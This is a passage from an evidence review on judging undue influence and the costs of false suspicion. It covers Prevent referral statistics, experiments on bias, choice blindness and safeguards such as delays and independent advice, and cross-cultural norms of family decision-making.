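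The Rice summary also reports that advisers used their new authority without any increase in misuse or complaints. This seems to be the only published evidence on wrongly delayed payments. It is encouraging but limited, because a count of complaints will miss customers who were embarrassed, assumed the broker knew best, or learned that they could not sue. Estimating how often holds are mistaken would require knowing how many holds firms placed and how many of the delayed payments turned out to be legitimate. Nobody seems to have published either number.

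The study also covers financial exploitation in general, and holds probably work better against some kinds than others. A fraudster who needs the money today may give up after a fifteen-day delay, but a husband who has spent two years persuading his wife that her children despise her can wait, and she will tell the broker she wants the payment to go through.

### Prevent and Channel

The closest thing to an official record of suspicious political change comes from Prevent, a British programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Since 2015, schools, hospitals, councils, prisons and the police have had a legal duty to take part. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), a teacher who notices something worrying discusses it with the member of staff responsible for pupils' safety. If they are still concerned, the school sends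 a form to the police, and specialist officers assess the person's susceptibility to radicalization and the risk of terrorism.

Officers can pass the case to a Channel panel. The local authority chairs the panel, which may include teachers, social workers and health professionals. The panel can adopt the case and offer a mentor, religious guidance or help with education and careers. Support is voluntary, and a parent or guardian must consent for anyone under 18. If the person refuses, the police may still manage any risk they see.

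Figures for the year to March 2025 come from the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025). For the year to September 2025, the record number of referrals comes from Rennolds's *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (2026), and figures for the later stages come from ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*. The two years overlap by six months.

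| Stage | Year to March 2025 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 8,778 | 10,293 |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 1,727 | 2,159 |
| Adopted by the panel | 1,472 | 1,810 |
| Consented to support, as a share of adopted cases | 55% | 56% |

About one referral in ten therefore led to agreed support. A change in counting explains most of the apparent rise in the share of referrals that panels adopted, from 7% to 17% in the year to March 2025. The Home Office used to count a case as adopted once the person consented, and now counts it when the panel makes its decision. On the old basis, the 767 people known to have consented would be about 9% of referrals, the same as the average for the previous nine years.

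### How many referrals were mistakes?

Critics argue that Prevent mostly identifies the wrong people. GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says* describes a report that found no counter-terrorism concerns about more than 90% of the 58,000 people referred since 2015. The critics also said the programme's model of radicalization was flawed, as there was no evidence that radicalization predicts who will become a terrorist.

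The second criticism is more serious because it applies even to referrals that officials accept. The 90% figure is probably too high. It is close to the share of people whom Channel did not adopt under the old way of counting, which included people who refused support as well as those whom the police thought harmless.

A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Counter-terrorism* (Jarvis, 2026), gave a much lower figure, classing 30% of the referrals in the year to March 2025 as people not at risk of radicalization. These were the referrals that required no further action, but according to the Home Office's notes, they also include people already receiving support from Prevent and people too dangerous for it. The figure also leaves out the half of all referrals that officials sent to other services, such as schools and doctors, and many of those people were presumably not being radicalized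 either.

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, gives a third figure in its November 2026 press release, *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high*. In the year to September 2025, 78% of Prevent referrals were ineligible for Channel, usually because officers thought the person was not at risk of radicalization. Officers directed 61% of the ineligible referrals to other services and treated some of the rest as more dangerous. A closed Prevent referral can therefore mean that officers thought the person was harmless, too risky for a voluntary programme, or something in between.

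Most referrals were probably false positives for radicalization, although many of the people referred needed some other kind of help. If a boy talked about killing because he was ill, his teacher was right to act, but Prevent was the wrong place for him and the police may not have needed to be involved. England's Children's Commissioner found that 79% of 4,715 referrals of children were closed without progressing. At least 65% of the cases that schools and colleges had reported to the police went back to education settings, and 93% of those never reached a panel.

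More than a third of the people referred in the latest year had at least one recorded mental health condition or form of neurodiversity, and 18% of all those referred were autistic. Staff could mistake an autistic teenager's intense interest in weapons or wars for a political commitment, or dismiss a real threat as a symptom. These figures don't show that the referrals were wrong.

### What Prevent can show about political change

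Little of this evidence concerns ordinary political conversions. In the latest year, 36% of the people referred were aged 11 to 15, and more than half had no identified ideology. They have little in common with, for example, a retired teacher who takes up a new cause and loses patience with her old friends.

Prevent officers also assess whether someone might become involved in terrorism, whereas a court that examines undue influence considers whether someone was manipulated. A person can arrive at violent beliefs freely, by reading and thinking, and should still concern Prevent. Somebody who is manipulated into handing her savings to a peaceful party should be a matter for the law on undue influence instead.

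Referrals with an identified ideology are more likely to progress. In the year to March 2025, panels adopted about 34% of the cases involving extreme right-wing concerns and 26% of those involving Islamist concerns, but only 7% of those with no ideology. Officers and panels knew about the ideology when they made their decisions, so the difference in rates doesn't establish that ideology is an accurate marker of danger.

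The outcomes of closed Channel cases also do not show whether the panels chose the right people. Of the 1,123 adopted cases that had closed by September 2025, the Home Office classed 85% as having no remaining radicalization concerns. Some of these people may have changed their minds with a mentor's help, but others were adopted only so that the panel could find out whether there was a problem. A harmless teenager adopted by mistake would therefore look like a success.

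The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that the programme helps many of the people it supports, but described its effect on terrorism as inherently difficult to prove. The report also warned that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which increases the risk that different areas will treat similar people differently.

### Southport

On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. Staff had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021 because of his interest in school shootings and terrorist attacks. Nobody identified a fixed ideology, and each time the case went no further. An official review later found that the case had been closed too early despite enough evidence to escalate it, according to Counter Terror Business' *Prevent referrals at record levels*.

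Lord Anderson then examined the Southport case and that of Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021 after an earlier Prevent referral. Ali had hidden his beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor, and the further meetings the police had commissioned never took place. In response to Lord Anderson's findings, the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) acknowledged that support in these cases had been unavailable, badly delivered or insufficient. According to UK Parliament, the Home Affairs Committee concluded in April 2026 that the referral system was unprepared for modern extremism.

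When Rudakubana was referred three times, officials were looking at many young people with violent interests, nearly all of whom would never kill anyone, so the need to act was less clear then than it is in hindsight. In the latest year, 8% of referrals, or about 820, were for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks. A mild response needs less certainty than a harsh one, so officials could reasonably offer all of these people a mentor but not lock them all up. The Home Office and the police still disagree about when such a person qualifies for Channel, so the response to a boy like Rudakubana may depend on which view his local panel takes.

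Serious violence appears rare among people referred to Prevent, by a rough estimate. Head Topics' *NAO Report Reveals Prevent Scheme Failures and High Crime Rates Among Referrals*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the NAO counted 156 people who committed or attempted serious crimes over four years after a referral. Of these, 67 cases involved terrorism-related offences, which include possessing banned material. The 156 people are about 0.3% of the critics' total of 58,000 people referred since 2015. This comparison is crude because it leaves out crimes outside those four years and doesn't account for crimes that support prevented, but even several times as many offenders would be a very small share.

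Referrals rose by 34% in the eight months after the Southport attack, compared with the same period a year earlier. The Home Office said that nobody could attribute the rise directly to the attack, and a witness told the UK Parliament that new guidance to professionals accounted for some of it. Panels discussed 20% of referrals in the year to March 2025, up from 13% the year before, although extra referrals made out of alarm might be expected to be weaker. Professionals may have begun to report serious cases they would once have missed, but officers may also have become more afraid of closing a case. The figures do not show how much each contributed, because officers decide which referrals reach a panel.

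### The costs of wrong flags

Many more people in these records came under suspicion than were followed up afterwards. In a single year, American agencies investigated 572,898 people without upholding an allegation. All of them were exposed to possible harm from the investigation, though some may have welcomed a visit from a helpful social worker. The median investigation took 36 days, so others may have spent a month with a partner or daughter under suspicion.

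Complaints did not rise, but there seem to be no other public figures on what customers lost when firms held legitimate payments.

The evidence on estrangement and wrongful guardianship consists almost entirely of individual cases. There seems to be no count of families that broke apart after a mistaken report to a protection agency, or of older people whom a court placed under guardianship because it wrongly believed somebody was controlling them. Such a count would be difficult because a family that reports a new partner may already have been close to breaking apart.

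The Home Office points out that a Prevent referral doesn't give anyone a criminal record. But officials collect personal information about people who have committed no crime, share it between agencies and may keep it for years or decades, according to The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism*. Open Rights Group's *Rising Prevent referrals and the runaway train of mass surveillance* objects that almost 400 of the children referred in the latest year were under ten. The claim that referral harms these children rests so far on testimony and reasonable fear.

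**Reluctance to seek help.** The figures suggest some reluctance. Total referrals to Prevent rose by 27% in the year to March 2025, but those from friends and family fell by 7% and those from the community by 25%. Relatives may fear what the police will do with a report about someone they love, or schools and police officers may have made the referrals first. The NAO criticized the Home Office for knowing too little about what stops people from making referrals. People who come to Channel's attention often refuse its support, too. In the year to March 2025, 616 did not consent, and a voluntary programme with a better reputation might have persuaded some of them.

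The losses from missed cases are easier to see, though the financial ones can't be compared with the deaths in Southport. The Congressional Research Service's *Elder Financial Exploitation* reports that in the year to June 2024 the US Department of Justice brought more than 300 enforcement actions over the alleged theft of nearly $700 million from more than 225,000 older people. The alleged thefts average about $3,100 per person, and their total is only a small part of the losses the FTC estimates.

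People notice missed cases more than mistaken suspicions because a murder leads to a public inquiry and an empty bank account leads to a police report, while a mistaken suspicion usually leads to a closed file. An official who looks only at the available records will therefore see a strong case for suspecting more people, whether or not missed cases do more harm overall.

Institutions could correct this fairly cheaply. Whenever a firm releases a held payment, it could record how long the customer waited and ask how the delay affected them. Protection agencies and Prevent could have someone independent of the original investigation contact a random sample of people six months after their cases close and ask whether they have lost friends, stopped seeing relatives or become less willing to ask for help. Some would refuse to talk, and some victims would defend the person exploiting them. Even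 so, the answers would be the first real measurement of how false alarms affect the people concerned.

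## Experiments on judging influence and on testing a decision

No two wills or referrals are alike, so when two officials reach different conclusions, we can't tell from their records whether the difference came from the officials or the cases. An experimenter can give many people the same case, or versions of it that differ in only one detail. Some of these experiments test the people who judge a change, and others test the person who has changed or the methods for checking a decision.

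### Two wills and 117 judges

Recupero, Christopher and colleagues (2015), in *Gender Bias and Judicial Decisions of Undue Influence in Testamentary Challenges*, sent a questionnaire to 827 probate judges in nine American states, and 117 returned it. Each judge read two short cases adapted from published decisions.

In the first case, a man dies of cancer at 58 and leaves his estate to a woman his will calls "my wife". They had exchanged vows abroad, and when they met she was still living with her seventh husband. His sons say he was afraid of her and that both of them were alcoholics. In the second case, a disabled 78-year-old woman in a nursing home leaves most of her estate to a 35-year-old social worker, who visits her regularly and controls her money as part of his job. She had told her lawyer he was her best friend.

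The real court found undue influence in the first case, but only 17.8% of the judges did. In the second case, 64.2% of the judges found it, although the real court had not. These differences do not prove that the judges were wrong, because the real courts had far more information than a paragraph and nobody knows whether their verdicts were correct.

The judges' disagreement with one another is more troubling, because they had all read much the same facts. These percentages imply that two judges picked at random would agree about the wife 71% of the time, but about the social worker only 54% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. Differences between the nine states' laws may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, the outcome of a case like the second one probably depends a great deal on which judge hears it.

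The researchers mainly wanted to know whether judges treat women's wills differently, as Murthy's count of appeals had suggested, so some judges read versions with the man's and woman's roles swapped. The swap made little difference. In the first case, 19.6% of judges found undue influence when the testator was a woman and 16.1% when the testator was a man. In the second, the figures were 61.5% and 65.6%. Even this small sample would probably have shown a gap as wide as Murthy's 30 points, but it could easily have missed a gap of ten points.

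Female judges found undue influence more often than male judges in two of the four versions: the first case with a female testator and the second case with a male testator. Their odds of finding it were about five times as high in both, but the margin of error for the first runs from 1.1 to 25, and the second result fell just short of statistical significance. Both differences come from the same form of the questionnaire, which only about 14 women completed, so they are far from independent.

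The judges may also have shown a subtler bias. Among those who found undue influence in the first case, judges who read about a female testator gave more weight to her illness and susceptibility, while those who read about a man gave more weight to suspicious circumstances. Each group had only about ten judges. The judges rated the testator's gender as the least important of 13 factors, but people can't always accurately report the reasons for their decisions.

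The 14% response rate limits all of these results. Nearly half of Rhode Island's judges replied, probably because several of the researchers worked there, but no other state exceeded 21%. Judges with a special interest in undue influence may have been more willing to answer. The respondents also made their decisions only on paper, with no real consequences.

### The name of the group

In *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992), Jeffrey Pfeifer asked people to read about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination. The description was identical for every reader except for the group's name, which was the Moonies, the Marines or the Catholic Church. The name significantly affected how readers rated both the group's techniques and the young man.

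The group's name should not have changed how the readers judged the techniques, because they had a description of them and a technique is no milder when a drill sergeant uses it. If the Unification Church harms more of its recruits than the Marines do, the name is evidence about what will happen to the young man, in the same way as a base rate. But most of what the readers knew about cults was second-hand.

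An accusation alone may have a similar effect. Pfeifer (1999), in *Perceptual Biases and Mock Juror Decision Making*, gave people the transcript of a child abuse or homicide trial. In some versions the defendant admitted involvement in a satanic cult, in others someone only alleged it, and in the rest nobody mentioned satanism. Mentioning it significantly affected ratings of guilt, even when it was only an allegation.

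No one seems to have directly repeated the 1992 experiment. The nearest support comes from surveys of vocabulary. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *‘Cult’ rhetoric in the twenty-first century*, collected more than 2,000 responses in 2021 and found that people saw "cult" and "brainwashing" as negative words but were more likely to consider "minority religion" neutral. This agrees with earlier work by Paul Olson, who compared "cult" with "new Christian church". This evidence shows that the words carry a judgment, but not that they change how someone reads the facts of a case.

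Belief in brainwashing was already widespread when Pfeifer did his first experiment. Richardson cites a random sample of 383 people in Nevada, of whom 78% believed in brainwashing and 30% thought it was needed to make someone join a religious cult. People who start from that belief don't need evidence about a particular convert, and the stories they hear are unlikely to change their minds. Thomas and Graham-Hyde quote an estimate that only about 0.23% of former members of new religions in Britain criticize their old movement in public. The rest may have had uneventful experiences, though some were surely hurt and preferred not to talk about it.

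A social worker could guard against this by writing down what a group does before she looks up its name. A convert's son could ask whether he would object to the same weekend retreat if his mother's old parish had organized it.

### "That isn't really her"

Relatives often say that a person who has changed is no longer herself. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that such judgments depend partly on whether the observer approves of the change. In their first study, people were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they thought morally good. In the second, observers' own values influenced what they took the true self to be.

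The original samples were small, with 130 and 201 people. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) preregistered their plan and repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Participants read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as a switch from one kind of computer to another. For each, they chose whether the change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or others, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the four good changes and 2.1 of the four bad ones to the true self, a real but moderate difference.

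The eight changes in the second study are closer to those that families quarrel over, and include an atheist becoming religious and a sexist coming to believe in equality. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change was the emergence of a true self that had always been there.

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
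| Conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Independents | 5.8 | 5.6 |

The effect of politics was much stronger than in the original study. It may have grown along with political hostility in the United States, or the first sample may have been too small to measure it well. Each average combines four changes, so the averages do not show how much people disagreed about the religious conversion alone.

People who disapprove of a convert's new belief tend to attribute it to the convert's circumstances. Cullen (2018), in *When do circumstances excuse?*, asked people why a woman had converted to Islam and analysed 183 answers. Those with more hostile attitudes to Muslims were more inclined to explain the conversion by her situation (a correlation of 0.48) and less inclined to explain it by something about her (a correlation of −0.33). They were also less likely to think that it expressed who she really was.

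The same paper describes a man called Sam who voted against his family's politics, which should be good evidence of his own convictions because voting with his family would have been easier. When Sam broke with a conservative family to vote liberal, conservatives rated his "most cherished values" as an explanation for his vote 1.2 points lower than liberals did. When he broke with a liberal family to vote conservative, the two groups rated his values about equally, so the bias was not symmetrical. Cullen suggests that conservatives saw two wrongs in the first case, the liberal vote and the disrespect for his parents.

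Another of Cullen's experiments found a similar pattern with luck. People read about a man in nineteenth-century America who either owned slaves or helped them escape. Participants were less likely to see slave-owning as an expression of his true self if they learned that he owed his upbringing to an accident of adoption. The same information made no difference when he helped people escape. A family could easily make the same distinction about a widow, explaining her new church by the neighbour who happened to invite her, without thinking that her old church needed an explanation.

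These findings are another reason to discount a relative's statement that "she would never do this", since it may only express disapproval. The relative's knowledge still has some value. The participants read a sentence or two about a stranger and had little except their own values to judge by, whereas a daughter may know that her mother has always refused to sign anything in a hurry. Nobody seems to have tested whether a child who likes a stepfather describes the mother's change differently from a sibling who dislikes him. Until someone does, an investigator can ask the daughter what she saw and heard, and leave aside whether it was in character for her mother.

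### Choice blindness

If observers are unreliable, asking the person herself may not solve the problem, because people can also be wrong about why they chose something, and even about what they chose.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called this effect "choice blindness".

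In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a paper questionnaire on moral questions that secretly reversed two of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said.

During a close Swedish election campaign, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked people how they meant to vote, gave them a survey on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, and then altered their answers to put them in the opposite camp (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the resulting summary of their politics. Afterwards, 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, a figure that includes people who had been undecided from the start.

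In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues found that people's views were still closer to the false answers a week later, and that the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for them. They replicated this result in a second experiment. In this study, though, participants corrected about half of the alterations.

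So if the widow confidently says "I decided this myself" and gives good reasons, that is weak evidence that the will was her idea. She might say the same if her partner had suggested it and she had come to believe it was her own idea. A visitor would learn more from details that somebody can check, such as whom she telephoned first and whether she had mentioned the idea to a friend before her partner raised it.

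The experiments give equal reason to doubt stories of manipulation. A former convert who now says the group controlled her mind may also be constructing an explanation afterwards, perhaps with help from people who want to hear it. And if arguing for a position strengthens it, relatives who repeatedly make a widow defend her new partner may be strengthening her opinion, whether or not it was originally hers. Nobody seems to have tested this in families.

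These experiments do not show that people are unaware of whom they love or what they believe. The altered answers were minutes old, nothing depended on them, and participants had no reason to suspect a trick. A person who has prayed every day for thirty years has many memories that would contradict a false report of her faith. Even in the Swedish election study, about half the participants would not consider changing sides. Sincere explanations can be wrong, but the experiments do not indicate how often they are wrong about marriages or religious vows.

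### A delay

Neither observers nor the person deciding can reliably say where a decision came from, so it may be better to change the conditions and see whether the person sticks with it. This can distinguish undue influence from free choice only if the two kinds of decision respond differently to the change. For example, a waiting period doesn't help to distinguish them if people reconsider at the same rate in both cases.

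There is some evidence that waiting improves decisions in general. *Waiting to Choose* (2022), by Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova, reports a field experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which people who had to wait between hearing about their options and choosing were more willing to hold out for a larger, later reward. This shows that a delay can reduce impatience, but no one in the experiment was manipulating the participants, so it did not test whether a delay helps people resist pressure.

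Consumer law has relied on delays for decades. In the United States, buyers usually have three business days to cancel a sale made at their door. When Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), most reported that customers seldom or never cancelled. Cancellation rates alone don't show whether few customers regretted buying, or whether those who did had not understood the notice or felt too embarrassed to act.

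A delay should work best when the pressure stops as soon as the influencer leaves. The schoolteacher Odorizzi might well have refused to resign if his superiors had given him a week. Like a payment hold, a delay does less when the persuasion can continue, as it would for the manipulated widow.

So if the widow passed the test, that would prove little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after two weeks 30% of manipulated people withdraw a gift, compared with 5% of people who chose freely. If an investigator had thought there was a 30% chance of undue influence, a withdrawal would raise that chance to 72%. But if the widow confirmed the gift, the chance would fall only to 24%, because most people in both groups (70% and 95%) confirm their gifts. Nobody seems to have measured the real percentages for gifts or wills.

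Delaying a final commitment can also make people less happy with a good decision. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of their own prints. Students who could still exchange it later liked it less than students whose choice was final. A happy couple might enjoy their engagement less if they had to treat it as provisional, although a study of prints is limited evidence about engagements.

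### A private interview

Doctors who screen for partner violence try to see the patient alone. A Cochrane review by Lorna O'Doherty and colleagues, *Screening Women for Intimate Partner Violence in Healthcare Settings* (2015), covered 13 trials of screening with 14,959 women. Screening roughly tripled the odds that staff would identify a victim, but it did not clearly increase referrals to support services.

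So asking reveals some hidden cases. However, the trials generally compared asking with not asking, and did not measure the effect of privacy itself. That would require interviewing some women in front of their partners, which an ethics committee would probably not allow where violence is possible.

In *Approaches to Screening for Intimate Partner Violence in Health Care Settings*, Harriet MacMillan and colleagues (2006) assigned 2,461 Canadian women to screening for partner violence by face-to-face interview, written questionnaire or computer. The women reported violence at broadly similar rates under all three methods, but liked the face-to-face interview least. An older person might likewise find it easier to report pressure on a form than to tell her lawyer about it.

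A private interview can help distinguish undue influence from a genuine change of heart when the victim knows what is happening but is too afraid to say so in front of others. It would help less with a widow who doesn't know she has been deceived, unless the interviewer also checked whether what she believes is true. There seems to be no trial testing whether private interviews detect undue influence, though lawyers routinely rely on them.

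### Warnings

Unlike courts, fraud researchers can stage the deception themselves. For *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Susanne Scheibe and colleagues warned past fraud victims about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer called them with a fake offer. Fewer people accepted it outright after a warning, even one about a different scam. A warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals but became somewhat less effective over time.

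Every offer in this experiment was fraudulent, so a participant who had become suspicious of everybody would have got a perfect score. To find out whether a warning helps people tell fraudulent offers from honest ones, researchers must include both. Steve Sheng and colleagues did so in *Who Falls for Phish?* (2010), in which 1,001 people role-played handling a mix of genuine and fraudulent emails. Training materials reduced the tendency to enter information on fraudulent websites by 40%, but some also made people slightly less likely to click on genuine links.

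Of all these methods, this one has the best evidence that it can tell true cases from innocent ones. It probably worked because fake emails contain things that genuine ones rarely do, such as a misleading web address. Similarly, a warning about suitors who ask for money before meeting describes something that genuine suitors rarely do. A warning about men who take an interest in widows would also cover genuine suitors, so it would mostly make lonely people lonelier.

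In *Revisiting the Romeo and Juliet Effect* (2014), Colleen Sinclair and colleagues found that disapproval from family and friends tended to go with weaker relationships. They found no sign of the Romeo and Juliet effect, the name researchers gave, after a 1972 study, to the old belief that parental opposition drives lovers together. A parent's romance that ends after the children object may therefore have been genuine, and its end is not evidence that the children were right about the new partner.

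### Independent advice

English judges ask whether advice freed a donor from someone's influence, but nobody seems to have run a trial of how often it does. The closest evidence comes from mortgage counselling. In 2006 Illinois required high-risk borrowers in ten postal districts to show their loan offers to an independent counsellor. *Do Financial Counseling Mandates Improve Mortgage Choice and Performance?* (2009), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, compared these districts with similar ones.

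Borrowers with low credit scores who saw a counsellor later defaulted about 4.5 percentage points less often than similar borrowers elsewhere. The researchers attributed most of this difference to lenders, who behaved differently once they knew that an outsider would look at the offer. Some borrowers also renegotiated their terms. Requiring an independent lawyer for every large gift might work in the same way, by discouraging manipulators before the lawyer gives any advice.

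The Illinois rule also reduced the supply of loans and the demand for them. Some of the lost loans must have been bad, but some people who could have repaid a mortgage presumably went without. Requiring advice before a gift could similarly stop a grateful patient from rewarding a faithful carer, if the patient found the appointment too expensive or too much trouble. The economists could at least recognize a bad loan afterwards, because the borrower defaulted. Gifts have no equivalent sign, so it is much harder to find out whether advice stops the gifts it should.

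### Contact with other people

The classic evidence on isolation comes from Solomon Asch's experiments, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of accomplices had unanimously given a wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about 37% of the time. When one other person answered truthfully, participants made only a quarter as many errors, and much of the benefit lasted after that person left.

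A convert or a new wife may similarly need only one friend outside the relationship to be able to say what she already thinks. That is a good reason to help her keep in touch with somebody. Such contact is less useful as a test of her decision, because there is no correct answer about a late marriage to check her opinion against, as there was for the length of the lines. If a widow begins to doubt her partner after a month of visits from her daughter, she may have recovered her own judgment, or her daughter may have talked her into it.

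Asch's truthful partner gave his own answer and did not argue. Relatives who want to learn something from restored contact would have to show the same restraint, for example by taking the widow to lunch without bringing up the will. An old friend who inherits nothing either way would be a better companion than a daughter. No one seems to have tested this in an experiment, but the response of the widow's new partner could also be informative. A contented partner might be glad of a free afternoon, while one who had invented a tax bill would have reason to worry that she might mention it.

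## Family decision-making across cultures

Most British or American couples would find it strange if a man wouldn't let his wife have lunch alone with an old friend. But in many families, relatives expect to sit in on each other's appointments, speak for their elders and share their money. Outsiders may see control and exploitation in what these families consider ordinary good manners.

### Community membership as a risk factor

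Two of the risk factors that Herrmann and colleagues collected concern a testator's background: "cultural subservience to an authority figure", listed next to illiteracy, and "cultural, religious, or language barriers", listed next to living in a remote place. Both plausibly describe vulnerability. Somebody who has obeyed her elder brother since childhood may find it hard to refuse him a legacy, and a testator who doesn't share a language with the lawyer has to trust whoever translates.

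But a Punjabi-speaking grandmother in Toronto who consults her brother before every large decision would have both markers even if she left everything to charity. If half the grandmothers in her community who are not under undue influence have both markers, the likelihood ratio would be only 2 even if every victim had them.

The British Columbia Law Institute's *Undue Influence Recognition and Prevention* (2022), a guide for lawyers and notaries, describes the cultural markers in more detail. Its examples include obedience to traditional authority figures in an extended family, and giving in to pressure for fear that the family will lose face if a quarrel becomes known. The second is better evidence of undue influence because somebody must have applied pressure. The guide also advises lawyers not to treat an unusual division of property as a warning sign in itself if it fits the norms of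 the client's community. For example, a client might include a distant relative whom she brought up with her own children.

Yet the guide relies on a majority custom too. It lists a relative who benefits disproportionately as a red flag, but makes an exception for spouses. It also allows married couples to see a lawyer together, although the lawyer should stay alert to pressure. A husband can therefore be present while his wife arranges to leave him everything, but an eldest son would come under suspicion if he were present while a parent did the same for him. The exception is sensible for Canadians in general, who often leave their property to a spouse, but it doesn't help families that customarily leave it to the eldest son.

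### Who should decide

In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues measured how much such expectations in medicine differ between four ethnic groups. They interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over, 200 from each group, at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County about an imaginary patient with incurable cancer.

| Share who agreed | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
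|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| A doctor should tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

Most Korean Americans (57%) and 45% of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support. At least 90% of people in every group thought the doctor should tell the family the truth, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether the doctor should also tell the patient.

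The differences between groups are large, but they are a poor way to predict what any one person wants. A doctor who assumed that every Korean American wanted the family to decide would have been wrong about 43% of them, and one who assumed that every European American wanted the patient to decide would have been wrong about 35%.

Among Korean Americans, only 25% of those over 80 thought the patient should know the diagnosis, compared with 52% of the younger ones, and those with more education were more likely to want the patient to decide. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" were more likely to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83% compared with 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to make the decision. So someone can adopt much of a new country's way of life and still expect their family to decide for them.

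People may also support a general rule that they don't want applied to themselves. Korean Americans in the same project tended to approve of life-sustaining technology in general but not for their own care. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* uses an interview with a typical respondent, aged 79, to explain the contradiction. A lawyer therefore can't tell what a client wants just from knowing what the client's community approves of.

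Blackhall and colleagues advised doctors to ask each patient whether she wants to hear about her condition and make the decisions herself or leave both to her family. A patient who chooses to leave them to her family has still exercised her autonomy. A lawyer drafting a will has less freedom to defer to the family, because the will must express the client's own wishes. The client can discuss it with her relatives, but the lawyer still needs to hear the instructions from her.

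### Whose money it is

In *Perceptions of elder abuse and help-seeking patterns*, Moon and Williams described 13 situations to older African American, white and Korean American women to study what they regarded as abuse. The groups differed significantly on six, and the Korean Americans were much less likely to see abuse. The groups differed less on situations involving money, only one of which clearly divided them.

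A later study by Moon and Benton found a much wider gap. According to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Understanding Elder Mistreatment in Asian American and Pacific Islander Communities* (2023), 45% of the older Korean Americans in that study thought it acceptable for an adult child to use a parent's money for the child's own purposes, compared with 2% of the white and African American participants.

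More than half of the Korean parents in Moon and Benton's study did not call the practice acceptable, so a social worker would be wrong to conclude that Korean parents don't mind losing their money. The answers also depend on how researchers ask. When Lee and Eaton (2009) described a son misusing his mother's money, 92% of older Korean immigrants saw mistreatment, but only 48% called it financial abuse. Many described it differently from an American investigator, calling it psychological abuse because the son's behaviour would upset his mother.

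The Diverse Elders Coalition (2014) reported a similar contrast among older Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in California. Fewer than 40% thought it was mistreatment when adult children borrowed money and didn't repay it. But 78.3% thought so when relatives told an older person that they would send her to a nursing home against her will. (The percentages suggest that only about 60 people took part.)

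Custom can also lead people to count as mistreatment things that aren't on a Western checklist. In a study covered by *Abuse of Chinese, Korean Elders Casts Shadow over Model Minority Myth*, Chinese and Korean participants considered it neglect if a son and his wife were unwilling to live with his elderly parents. *Financial Maltreatment of Chinese American Elders* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that 9.2% of participants had experienced financial exploitation and another 1.5% financial neglect, a category that came from focus groups with the elders. A son who moves in with his father and pays the bills shows several markers of undue influence, but if he stayed away, his father's friends might consider it neglect.

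Some views of elder mistreatment vary less across cultures. Anetzberger, Korbin and Tomita (2000), in *Defining Elder Mistreatment in Four Ethnic Groups Across Two Generations*, questioned European American, African American, Puerto Rican and Japanese American elders and baby-boomer caregivers. Participants most often chose psychological neglect as the worst thing a relative could do to an older person. According to *Mistreatment of API Elders*, a research brief on Asian and Pacific Islander elders, Moon has also cautioned that ethnicity may not strongly predict a person's beliefs. She recommended considering social and economic circumstances and how far someone has adapted to American life.

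### The father and his eldest son

Suppose an 81-year-old widower has moved from Korea to Vancouver to live with his eldest son. The son books an appointment with a lawyer, drives his father there and interprets for him. When the son says that his father wants to leave him the house and have his two sisters and younger brother share the savings, which are worth much less, the father nods.

The father and son together show at least eight of the published markers of undue influence, including the father's age, the language barrier, their shared home, and the fact that the son arranged the appointment and speaks for him. Most of these are present because the father is an old man who lives with his son in a country whose language he doesn't speak.

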